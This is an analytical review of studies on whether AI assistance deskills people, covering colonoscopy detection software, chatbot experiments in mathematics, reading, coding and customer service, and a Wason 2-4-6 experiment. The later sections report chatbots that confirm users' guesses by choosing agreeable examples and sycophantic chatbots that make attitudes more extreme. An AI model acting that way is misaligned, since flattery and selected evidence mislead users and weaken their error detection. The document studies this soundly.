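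Okumura and colleagues divided the doctors into high and low detectors, depending on whether their ADR had been at least 25% before the software arrived. In colonoscopies without AI, the high detectors' results improved over the three years, while the low detectors' results did not change significantly. Some high detectors will have scored above 25% at the start partly through luck, and their later results would tend to fall even if their skill stayed the same, which makes the group's improvement more impressive. Low detectors' results would tend to rise for the same reason, so a flat result could hide a small decline in skill.

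An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), welcomed the study as the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. It also noted that the study covered one centre, included no beginners and had developers of the software on its team. The matching made patients in the two kinds of room comparable, but measuring a decline over time means comparing early patients with late ones, and matching by room does not guarantee that those were comparable. The study also had no group of doctors who never used the software, so ordinary improvement over three years could have hidden a loss of skill.

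Henry and East (2026) raise another criticism in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. They note that doctors found more large adenomas in the rooms without AI, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. They suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team answers that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, too large for a doctor to need software to see them. The team thinks it more likely that the patients differed in some way the matching missed.

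The figures in the reply are inconsistent. It gives 79 high-grade adenomas and 31 cancers in the group without AI, with rates of 4.6% and 1.8%, but out of 2,356 patients those counts would be 3.4% and 1.3%. If the counts are right, the difference in high-grade adenomas (72 with AI, 79 without) almost disappears, and the difference in cancers (16 with AI, 31 without) shrinks but remains. The team's explanation also complicates its main result. If sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI, they would have raised the unaided detection rate, and could have hidden a decline if their share grew over time.

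### Before, during and after in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied 5,013 colonoscopies performed by thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers expected the AI to help both groups and hoped the improvement would last once the AI was removed.

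The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' rise with the AI on was significant. Neither group's results changed significantly from the first phase to the last, so the study found no lasting improvement or decline.

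This outcome is weaker than ADR. Doctors judged the size of each polyp by eye, with an instrument for comparison, and no pathologist had to confirm that it was an adenoma. Pedersen and colleagues think inexperienced doctors may overestimate sizes, which might explain why they outscored experienced doctors in every phase. The measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, the kind the software most often helps doctors find, so the study would have missed a decline in doctors' ability to spot them.

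In the last phase, three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed only 17, 25 and 14 colonoscopies, instead of the planned 100. All three had been below the group's average at the start, so doing fewer procedures raised the average at the end. Giving each doctor the same weight as in the first phase lowers the final figure from 36.3% to 30.1%, slightly below the starting point. The apparent rise therefore came from a change in who was doing the colonoscopies. Patients in the last phase were also older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and both changes raise detection. The researchers' statistical model, which allows for differences between doctors, gives an odds ratio of 1.03, or almost no change.

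Practice could also have offset a loss of skill among inexperienced doctors, whose colonoscopies in the last phase took place on average 17 months after those in the first.

The experienced doctors provide the closest comparison with the Polish study. Their odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end of that interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study does not rule out a decline nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the six doctors got worse and the others improved, with changes ranging from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 13.

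The software did not raise these doctors' detection rate while it was on, so they may also have relied on it too little for its removal to matter. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to it, and report that some found its sound signal disturbing. Other clinics have had similar results. At Zhou's unit at Stanford, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients when they used detection software and 41.8% when they did not, and the unit stopped using it.

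### Testing during exposure or after removal

Pedersen and colleagues propose that the Polish and Norwegian results differ because of when the tests took place. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A decline that appears while doctors use AI and fades after they stop would produce both results.

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
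|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 53, no novices | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Still using AI at other times? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unaided colonoscopies after AI arrived | 648 | 2,356 | 1,521 |
| Period of testing | 3 months | 3 years | Several months after removal |
| Measure | Adenomas | Adenomas | Polyps of 5 mm or more |
| Result without AI | Fell by 6 points | No decline | No significant change |

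In their reply to the letters, even Budzyń and colleagues describe their finding as reduced performance after AI "withdrawal". That word can obscure this difference in timing, because their doctors had the software back on the next AI day.

A test during continued use measures how someone performs on a day when the aid happens to be missing, so the result can reflect a habit of waiting for the green box that the person hasn't had time to drop. A test some months after removal measures performance once such habits have had time to fade. Deskilling in the strict sense should appear in both tests. If performance declines during use but recovers after removal, the cause looks more like complacency that carries over from one day to the next. The students in the spacecraft simulation recovered in the same way but much faster, and began catching faults again soon after the aid first failed.

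The proposal is plausible, but the Japanese result counts against it. Okumura states in a reply to Henry and East that doctors performed colonoscopies with and without the software throughout the study. They were in the same position as the Polish doctors but showed no decline, so timing alone can't explain all three studies. Unaided detection may dip in the first months and then recover as doctors get used to switching. A three-year trend could easily hide such a dip, but nobody has tested this explanation.

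The Polish and Norwegian results could also differ because the researchers counted different things. The Polish ADR fell while the detection rate for advanced adenomas stayed level, and the Norwegian rate for polyps of 5 mm or more also stayed level. We would expect this pattern if AI use made doctors worse only at spotting small growths. The Japanese study, which counted adenomas of every size, doesn't fit this explanation either.

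The two results may also differ less than the studies' headlines suggest. The Polish odds ratio was 0.69 and the Norwegian one for experienced doctors was 0.93. If the true effect were the same in both countries, a gap at least that wide would still arise by chance about 7% of the time. This calculation is rough because the studies measured different outcomes. A decline of two or three points would be compatible with both results.

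Together, the studies make a large, lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors unlikely, although only the Norwegian study tested for one directly. They do not rule out a smaller or temporary loss. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to test the same doctors on AI-free days during the period when the software is in use, and again after it is removed. The Polish study had no removal phase, and the Norwegian study had no AI-free days during the period of use.

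A temporary decline would still matter to patients. Clinics that adopt the software usually intend to keep it, so their doctors will work unaided mainly when it breaks down or when they cover a clinic that doesn't have it. Patients examined at those times would be seen by a doctor whose unaided performance was still reduced, even if it would recover after some months without AI.

### Doctors who learned with the software

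Beginners who train with AI may never develop the skills that experienced doctors had before it arrived, a risk called never-skilling. Orzeszko and colleagues looked for it in Kraków by comparing three doctors who had trained with detection software with three who had trained without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training.

The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the other doctors. They found sessile polyps, which are flat and easy to overlook, in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1%. They also seem to have spent a minute longer inspecting the colon as they withdrew the scope, although withdrawal times were missing for 38% of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the doctors learned to look carefully because the AI alerted them often during training.

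The difference in ADR is less certain than its confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.6 points suggests. The study had 6,000 patients, but it compared training between two groups of only three doctors. Among the inexperienced doctors in Norway, individual detection rates before any AI use ranged from 22% to 46%. When doctors vary that much, two groups of three will often differ by five points whatever their training. The study gives no sign of never-skilling, but it had too few doctors to show that training with AI makes better doctors.

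### What European endoscopists now advise

*Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2026) sets out the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's training curriculum for AI. Its lead author, Yuichi Mori, also worked on the Polish and Norwegian studies. At least 90% of the voting experts supported each of its six statements. Under the curriculum, doctors should, for example, have basic competence in standard endoscopy before they use AI, and should train not to rely on it exclusively. The statements are expert opinion, because the task force found too few prospective studies to grade the evidence. The task force also made no recommendation on whether trainees should start with AI or first learn without it.

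Under the statement most relevant to lost skill, clinics should monitor indicators such as ADR before, during and after introducing an AI system. According to the curriculum, clinics might also consider withdrawing a system if they see unwanted effects, and a washout period might be necessary to observe its influence on doctors' ability. Van de Sande and colleagues give more specific advice for the period while AI is in use. They want hospitals to record performance with and without AI as separate indicators and to schedule regular practice with the AI off.

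Even separate records would take a long time to reveal a problem in one doctor. If a clinic keeps a cumulative sum for a doctor whose unaided detection rate has fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%, as in Poland, the total should fall behind the old rate by an average of six patients per hundred, but it also varies by luck. The expected shortfall would take about 225 unaided colonoscopies to reach twice the typical variation from luck. About three-quarters of the doctors surveyed said they used the software in more than 80% of their screening and surveillance colonoscopies, according to AGA's July 2026 report on a large study of American veterans' clinics, *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. A doctor who performs 600 colonoscopies a year and uses the software in 80% of them would need almost two years to reach 225 without it. The patients examined without it may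 also differ from the rest unless they are chosen at random.

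## Unassisted tests after AI help with mathematics, code and customer service

Unlike the colonoscopy studies, experiments with chatbots randomly assign people to use AI or go without it, though most last minutes instead of months. One group works with an AI assistant and then takes a test without it, while a control group works without AI throughout. If the AI group scores lower, its members may have lost an ability, missed practice that taught the control group something, or stopped trying as hard.

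### Fractions with a chatbot in the sidebar

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 increasingly difficult fraction problems. For the first 12, the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it every problem and solution in advance, so participants could get a solution just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of them and the control group solved 74%.

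Much of that gap probably comes from how the researchers excluded participants. To remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. If both groups started with the same share of weak solvers, about 44 of the 185 people left in the AI group would have been excluded without the chatbot's help. If those 44 solved none of the test problems, the other 141 would have averaged 75%, and the gap would vanish. This is an extreme case, since some of the 44 would have solved a problem or two, but it makes the first experiment poor evidence on its own.

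Liu and colleagues corrected the flaw in a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone did three easy problems before the chatbot appeared, and the researchers excluded people who solved none of these. The exclusion rates were then almost equal, at 12% and 13%. The control group also got a sidebar, which showed the solutions to the three easy problems and disappeared when the chatbot did, so both groups had the same interruption. This time the AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group 77%.

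The control group's score was only slightly higher than in the first experiment, while the AI group's had risen by 14 points. We would expect this if the first AI group had included many people who couldn't do fractions. The new sidebar probably mattered less, because it should have narrowed the gap by lowering the control group's score. The remaining gap of six points is statistically significant (P = 0.019) but small. Over three problems, it comes to one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people.

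### Giving up and getting it wrong

Participants could skip any problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the score, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a decision not to try. The third experiment used the same arrangement with 201 people and reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. Participants answered five questions with or without GPT-5 and then three alone. The table gives the results of the final tests.

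| | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The AI group did not skip significantly more problems than the control group in the second fractions experiment. In all three experiments, its extra skips make up only about half of its shortfall in correct answers. Even if the AI group had solved every extra problem it skipped, it would still have given more wrong answers than the control group.

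Skipping separates effort from ability less neatly than Liu and colleagues suggest, because people also skip problems they can't do, and someone who has lost interest can type a guess instead of skipping. The reading experiment is better evidence because practice is less likely to affect its results. Fractions improve with practice, so the control group may have learned something from a dozen unaided problems that the AI group did not. But answering five reading questions, or letting a chatbot answer them, would hardly change how well someone reads, so reduced effort is the likeliest explanation for most of the reading gap. Liu and colleagues suggest that people might come to expect tasks to be quick once a chatbot has finished several in seconds, so the same work feels harder alone. They tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day.

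In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked people in the AI group how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems, and the 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The 12% who said they had not used the chatbot solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group, which had also worked unaided. The chatbot can't have caused that gap, so the people who didn't use it must have been more able or more motivated from the start, although the three easy problems at the beginning had shown no significant difference between the groups. Similar differences could explain some or all of the low score among people who asked for answers, so these results don't establish that asking for answers is harmful and asking for hints is not. The researchers caution that this comparison is not necessarily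 causal.

### Logic puzzles with a price on help

In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people also chose whether to ask for help, but the researchers randomised what it cost. The 124 participants arranged six objects in the order that a set of rules required. Each solved puzzle earned a point, and points earned a cash bonus. Participants worked without AI for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, and then without AI again. During the middle phase, 42 people had no AI. The others could reveal the correct position of one object by giving up 0.1 points in the low-cost group or 0.18 points in the high-cost group.

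In the last phase, the three groups were equally accurate (P = 0.91). The low-cost group was slower, averaging 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for the group without AI and 87 for the high-cost group. All three groups placed more objects correctly per minute than they had at the start. The experiment therefore gives no sign that people lost ability, though the low-cost group may have learned less. Even that is uncertain, because the difference in improvement between the low-cost and no-AI groups was significant only by a lenient standard (a one-sided test at the 10% level). The effect of price on how often people asked for help was also significant only by that standard.

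Wu and colleagues give more prominence to a comparison between groups that were not formed by random assignment. After the AI was removed, people who had requested help placed 3.42 objects a minute, and people who had not placed 3.86. People who find the puzzles hard have more reason to ask for help, so the groups may have differed from the start. The 75 people who made no request were the 42 who had no AI to ask and 33 who could have asked but chose not to.

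Self-selection also affects another of their results. The share of time people spent thinking before they asked for help predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests did not. The statistical model adjusts for initial ability, but it can't adjust for how much someone enjoyed the puzzles. Still, the result fits the idea that help does the most harm when it replaces an attempt.

The bonus may explain why accuracy held up here but fell in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, who paid everyone a flat fee. People who had become used to help still had a reason to get the answer right, and they took longer to answer. We can't be sure, because the two sets of experiments differ in too many other ways, and a fall of a few points could easily go undetected in groups of about 40.

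### A tutor that withholds the answer

In the 2025 journal article *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised, and then they took a closed-book exam in which each problem closely resembled one they had practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades, which gave them a stronger reason to try than an ungraded test would.

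The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with books and notes alone, with an open chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a guided tutor. Both AI tools ran on GPT-4. During practice, pupils scored about 28% with books and notes, 42% with the open chatbot and 65% with the guided tutor. In the unassisted exam, the books-and-notes classes scored 32%, the open-chatbot classes about 27% and the guided-tutor classes about 32%. The study is known for the 17% reduction with the open chatbot, which corresponds to this gap of five percentage points, about a sixth of 32.

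Teachers helped write the guided tutor's instructions, which contained the correct solution to each problem, common mistakes and advice on how to respond. Before helping, the tutor asked pupils to show their work and say where they were stuck. It then gave the smallest hint possible, and a larger one if they were still struggling. It had to point out any wrong step and explain why it was wrong. It was never to give the full solution, and pupils who typed only the right answer had to explain it.

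In one problem, for example, pupils had to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. Some pupils say that the slope of the given line is 2, because that is the number in front of x. The tutor was instructed to warn them that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope. It rearranges to y = (2/3)x + 5/3, so the slope is 2/3. The pupil still had to find the new line.

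The open chatbot gave away answers, many of them wrong. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. Its errors could have taught pupils bad methods (mis-skilling). To check, Bastani and colleagues compared each practice problem with the exam problem that resembled it. Where the chatbot often made reasoning errors, pupils did worse in practice but not detectably worse on the matching exam problem. The evidence on arithmetic errors was less clear. The main harm seems to have come from pupils skipping work, which would make withholding answers the more important safeguard.

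The practice results also show that pupils missed the chatbot's errors. Its arithmetic slips should have been easier to spot than its faulty reasoning, but both lowered practice scores by about the same amount. Most pupils had apparently copied the answers without checking them. Pupils with the open chatbot did not realise they had learned less than the control classes. Those with the guided tutor thought it had improved their exam results, although their scores matched the control group's.

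The exam result is best described as missed learning, because the pupils were still learning the topics and the control classes got practice that the open-chatbot classes largely avoided. The guided tutor prevented the harm but did not improve on books in the exam, even though practice scores more than doubled. AI help can improve learning, however. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a 2024 experiment with 274 people in which mathematics help written by ChatGPT produced a learning gain of 17%, compared with about 2% for people who got no help.

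The guided tutor's instructions were to be encouraging and to point out mistakes, so an assistant can be friendly without being affirming. But comparing the tutor with the open chatbot doesn't isolate the effect of affirmation, because the tutor was also more accurate and withheld answers. None of the other experiments on fractions, reading, puzzles, code or customer service varied whether the assistant approved of the user's work.

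### Finding bugs in unfamiliar code

The test closest to error detection was in programming. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, one to print a message every second while other functions ran and one to retrieve records and handle missing ones. All of them could search the web, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution.

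Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (P = 0.010) and had not finished the programs significantly faster. Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, gives average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions. One asked people to find the error in code that incorrectly opened a "nursery", the structure Trio uses to manage tasks running together. Shen and Tamkin think the control group did better because it had made more mistakes. While writing the programs, the median programmer ran into three errors in the control group and one in the AI group. The control group's errors also more often involved Trio itself, such as forgetting to wait for a function to finish. People had to work out the cause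 of these errors before they could continue, and they miss that practice when a capable assistant prevents the errors.

If an affirming assistant praised a programmer's own faulty code, the programmer would still find many of the errors when the program crashed. The analyst writing a memo on claims costs has no such check, so if the chatbot approves a growth rate that starts from the wrong year, nothing else on her screen will reveal the mistake.

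The debugging result has limits. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, so a gap that stands out among several may be partly due to chance. People answering a debugging question also know that there is a bug, so their answers can't show whether they would have noticed it unprompted. Shen and Tamkin don't report false-alarm rates, so the scores can't be divided into sensitivity and criterion. None of the participants had used Trio before, so the AI group learned less rather than losing skills they already had, although Shen and Tamkin write of an "erosion" of skills.

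Some ways of using the assistant were associated with good scores. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| How people used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
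| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the control group, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. The groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, those in the top rows may have been more curious or more experienced programmers.

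The last row is the most relevant to people who use AI to check their own work, as the analyst does. The four people in that row asked the assistant to find their mistakes or confirm there were none, and they had the lowest scores and the longest times. Across the AI group, people who used a larger share of their messages for debugging tended to score lower (r = −0.41). Handing over the checking may have stopped them from learning to do it, but it is just as plausible that people who were already struggling asked for more checks. Other researchers have tried debugging with a deliberately agreeable chatbot, but everyone in this study's AI group had the same assistant.

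In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people without an assistant used AI anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. For the main study they used a different recruitment platform and checked the screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use outside AI. If a quarter of their second control group had secretly used a chatbot that was always right, and nobody in the AI group had done so during the test, the control group would have scored about seven points higher even if the two groups were equally skilled, which is slightly more than the gap they found. An imbalance that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the gap.

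### Customer service during outages

The best evidence that AI help can improve people's unaided work comes from a study of 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) examined their work as the company introduced a tool built on GPT-3. The tool read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents using the tool resolved 15% more problems an hour on average.

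Sometimes the tool broke down for a few minutes or hours. An outage might affect agents who logged in after the crash but not colleagues already at work, or affect one server but not another. Which agents lost the tool therefore had little to do with their skill, so the outages were a natural experiment that approximates random assignment. The agents were in a similar position to the Polish endoscopists on their days without AI.

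During outages of the AI tool, customer service agents' chats were 15% to 25% shorter than before they first had it. If the agents had come to depend on the tool, their chats should have become longer. Agents who had used it for three months were much faster during an outage than they had been originally, but those who had used it for only a month were not. Only agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start showed this improvement. Experience on the job is an unlikely explanation, because agents who ignored the suggestions also gained experience but got no faster.

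The agents may have learned where the pupils did not because they were copying something they could reuse. A good opening question for one customer with a payroll problem will work for the next, and the agent sees at once how the customer responds, whereas the answer to one fraction problem doesn't help a pupil solve another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the tool gave specific suggestions during every working day, while managers reviewed only a few chats a week.

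The estimates are noisy because outages were rare. When the tool was working, chats were only 10% to 15% shorter than before its introduction, so, surprisingly, agents seem to have been faster during outages than with the tool. This may be partly because reading the suggestions takes time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also note that the chats during outages may have been of a different kind. If they were easier, the estimates overstate how much the agents learned.

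This study had the best chance of the group to find deskilling, because many of the agents already knew the job and used the AI for months. But during outages it measured only speed, and an agent who overlooks half of a complaint can finish the chat early. While the tool was working, the most skilled agents increasingly followed its suggestions, although the quality of their chats fell slightly. We don't know whether they also overlooked more during outages, because the researchers had no record of which chats had solved the customer's problem.

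## A chatbot that confirms the user's guess in a rule-finding task

Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested what happens when an assistant sides with the user, using a puzzle in which most people's first guess is wrong. A chatbot responded to the guess with examples. Some versions of the chatbot gave examples that fitted the guess, and others gave examples that could contradict it. Participants could solve the puzzle only by noticing that their guess was mistaken. The experiment therefore tests a simple kind of error detection in people who are still using the chatbot.

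### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The original puzzle comes from Wason's (1960) *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, or triples, and he told them whether each one fitted the rule. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

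Only six students got the rule right the first time. The most common wrong answer was that the numbers go up in twos. A student with this guess might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, hear that both fitted the rule, and feel sure. Students whose first answer was wrong had tried fewer than four triples on average, nearly all consistent with their ideas about the rule. Those whose first answer was right had tried eight, including many that conflicted with their ideas. Even after Wason told students that a rule was wrong, just over half of their next triples still fitted it.

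Wason thought the students were looking for confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that they were using a "positive test strategy", testing cases they expected to fit, and that this is often sensible. The strategy fails in Wason's puzzle because any triple that goes up in twos is also in increasing order, so the answer is always "yes". Only a triple that breaks the guess, such as 2, 4, 7, can show that the guess is wrong. If the true rule had been "three even numbers", a student could have refuted the same guess by proposing 1, 3, 5, which goes up in twos but contains no even numbers.

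Positive tests are often the better choice when someone is looking for something rare. Suppose the insurance analyst has a rule of thumb for spotting the 100 wrong figures among her 1,000. The rule picks out 100 figures, of which 60 are wrong. If she checks one of those 100, she has a 40% chance of finding that it is correct, which would show her that the rule is flawed. If she checks one of the other 900, her chance of finding an error that the rule missed is only 40 in 900, or 4.4%.

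A person who tests an example that fits their guess learns something only if the answer can be no. In Batista and Griffiths's version of the puzzle, the true rule was "even numbers", and the chatbot supplied examples that followed it. If the chatbot also made its examples fit a participant's guess that the numbers go up in twos, it could offer 8, 10, 12, but not 1, 3, 5, which breaks the rule, or 4, 20, 6, which doesn't fit the guess. None of its examples could then show that the guess was wrong.

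### Why the examples make people surer but no more accurate

Batista and Griffiths start with an ideal reasoner who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. If p(h) is her belief in a rule h before she sees an example d, her belief afterwards is

p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)

Here p(d | h) is the chance of seeing that example if the rule is true, and p(d) is the overall chance of seeing it, given everything she believes.

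Suppose a user is undecided between a narrow rule, "even numbers going up in twos", and the true, broader rule, "even numbers". A triple that fits both favours the narrow rule, because that rule allows fewer triples. *The Number Game & the Size Principle*, an online teaching text, gives the probability of n examples under a rule as (1/size)ⁿ, where size is the number of examples the rule allows. If the narrow rule allowed 25 triples and the broad one 100, each triple that fitted both would be four times as likely under the narrow rule.

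Each such triple therefore multiplies the odds on the narrow rule by four. After three triples, the odds have gone from 1:1 to 4:1, 16:1 and then 64:1, and her belief in the wrong rule has risen from 50% to 80%, 94% and then 98.5%. A single triple that breaks the narrow rule, such as 4, 20, 6, would reduce that belief to zero, no matter how many fitting triples she had already seen.

Her conclusion would be justified if the triples were drawn at random from those that fit the true rule. If the broader rule were true, only a quarter of these would also fit the narrow rule, and three in a row would do so once in 64 attempts on average. But the chatbot picked the triples because they fitted what she had said, so she is wrong to treat them as independent evidence. It would find a fitting triple whichever rule was true, which makes such a triple equally likely under both rules. If she knew this,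 her belief would stay at 50%.

To apply the same numbers to a population, suppose 800 people are equally undecided between the narrow rule and the broad one, and 400 name each. Each person sees one example drawn to fit the rule they named.

- All 400 who named the narrow rule see a triple that fits it, so their belief in it rises to 80%.
- Of the 400 who named the broad rule, 100 happen to see a triple that also fits the narrow rule, and their belief in the narrow rule rises to 80% too.
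- The other 300 see a triple that breaks the narrow rule, and their belief in it falls to zero.

Everyone is now surer than before, but average belief in the wrong rule is still 50%, because 500 people are at 80% and 300 are at zero. If all 800 had instead seen a random example of the true rule, 200 would be at 80% and 600 at zero, and the average would have fallen to 20%.

This holds for any number of rules, provided that people name each rule as often as they believe it. The chance that a chatbot shows someone example d is then the sum of p(d | h) × p(h) over all the rules, which is exactly p(d). Weighting the updated beliefs by that chance gives

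Σ p(d) × p(h | d) = Σ p(d | h) × p(h) = p(h)

where the sums run over all possible examples. Average belief in every rule stays where it started. The calculation never uses the true rule, so the examples carry no information about it.

### What 557 people did

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who each spent about five minutes on three rounds of the puzzle. They divided the participants among five versions.

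| Version | What determined the examples | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | Random draws from the true rule | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Chatbot told to contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Chatbot told to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Chatbot told to support the guess | 8.4% |
| Default | Chatbot with no special instructions | 5.9% |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those with the default chatbot, and their lead over each of the other versions is too large to attribute to chance. The other differences are much less certain. With about 110 people in each version, the difference between the disconfirming and default chatbots is of borderline statistical significance by a rough calculation. The differences between the disconfirming and confirming chatbots and between the agreeable and default chatbots could easily be due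 to chance.

The confirming and default chatbots' discovery rates did not differ significantly, and Batista and Griffiths call them statistically equivalent. However, their test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, twice the default chatbot's discovery rate, so rates of 17% and 6% would also have counted as equivalent.

The results for confidence were clearer. From the first round to the last, people's confidence in their rule rose 9.5 points on a 100-point scale with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 with the default one. It fell 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and 56.8 with random sequences. The confirming and default chatbots did not differ significantly (P = 0.16), but both differed clearly from the disconfirming one. The 5.4-point rise with the default chatbot was also significant.

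These increases are far smaller than the increase from 50% to 98.5% in the worked example. Participants may have started out fairly sure of their guess, which would leave little room for an increase, or they may have given the chatbot's examples less weight than an ideal reasoner would.

The confidence ratings are probably a better measure of error detection than the discovery rates, because to find the rule, a participant had to reject the first guess and also think of the right one, which is a separate skill. Confidence fell sharply with random sequences, which suggests that many people realised their guess was wrong without working out the answer. With the default chatbot, people on average became slightly surer of a guess that was nearly always wrong.

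The much smaller fall with the disconfirming chatbot is surprising, since one clear counterexample should refute a guess. Perhaps that chatbot often failed to produce one. Language models themselves have trouble testing guesses. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), an analysis of 1,200 rule-discovery games played by language models, models that relied more on positive tests were much less likely to find the rule.

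That habit may also help explain why a chatbot with no special instructions behaved like one told to support the guess. Batista and Griffiths offer other possible reasons. A model may treat a stated guess as a request to verify it, or it may have learned during training that users give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. The result could differ with a newer model.

### Selected evidence and praise

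Users of the agreeable chatbot found the rule at least as often as users of the default chatbot, so praise did no detectable harm beyond what the default chatbot already did. But the choice of examples made a large difference. This suggests that an affirming assistant misleads people mainly through the evidence it selects, and that making its tone less flattering would help little.

The experiment can't settle this, because the agreeable chatbot also chose examples and may have chosen them much as the default chatbot did. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers would need to add praise to the random sequences and see whether people still found the rule 29.5% of the time.

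Steve Rathje and colleagues separated the two more directly in experiments on political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes the third experiment, which used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to compare the effects of one-sided facts and validation. The one-sided facts drove the attitude changes, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation. Participants also viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

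People's accounts of why they changed their minds are consistent with this. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. The researchers coded explanations from 584 people who became less convinced. Most cited the AI's facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise. People do not always know what persuaded them, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies the facts.

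Praise could still matter in ways these studies did not measure. If people enjoy validation, they may return more often to the assistant that offers it and see more of its one-sided evidence. Praise for finished work also differs from praise for a guess. When the chatbot compliments the analyst's memo without giving reasons, the compliment is the only evidence she has about the memo's quality.

### What five minutes with one puzzle leaves open

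Everyone in the experiment received examples from a chatbot or a random source, so the experiment doesn't show whether the default chatbot was worse than no help. Wason's students aren't a valid comparison because they had a different rule and chose their own triples.

The random sequences are also an unrealistic standard for a real assistant. The researchers could draw random examples that fit the rule because they had invented it. When the analyst asks whether claims costs will fall, nobody knows the correct answer, so an assistant can't sample from it in the same way. The nearest equivalent would be an assistant that looks for evidence without regard to her view, or one that looks for evidence against her view as carefully as evidence for it.

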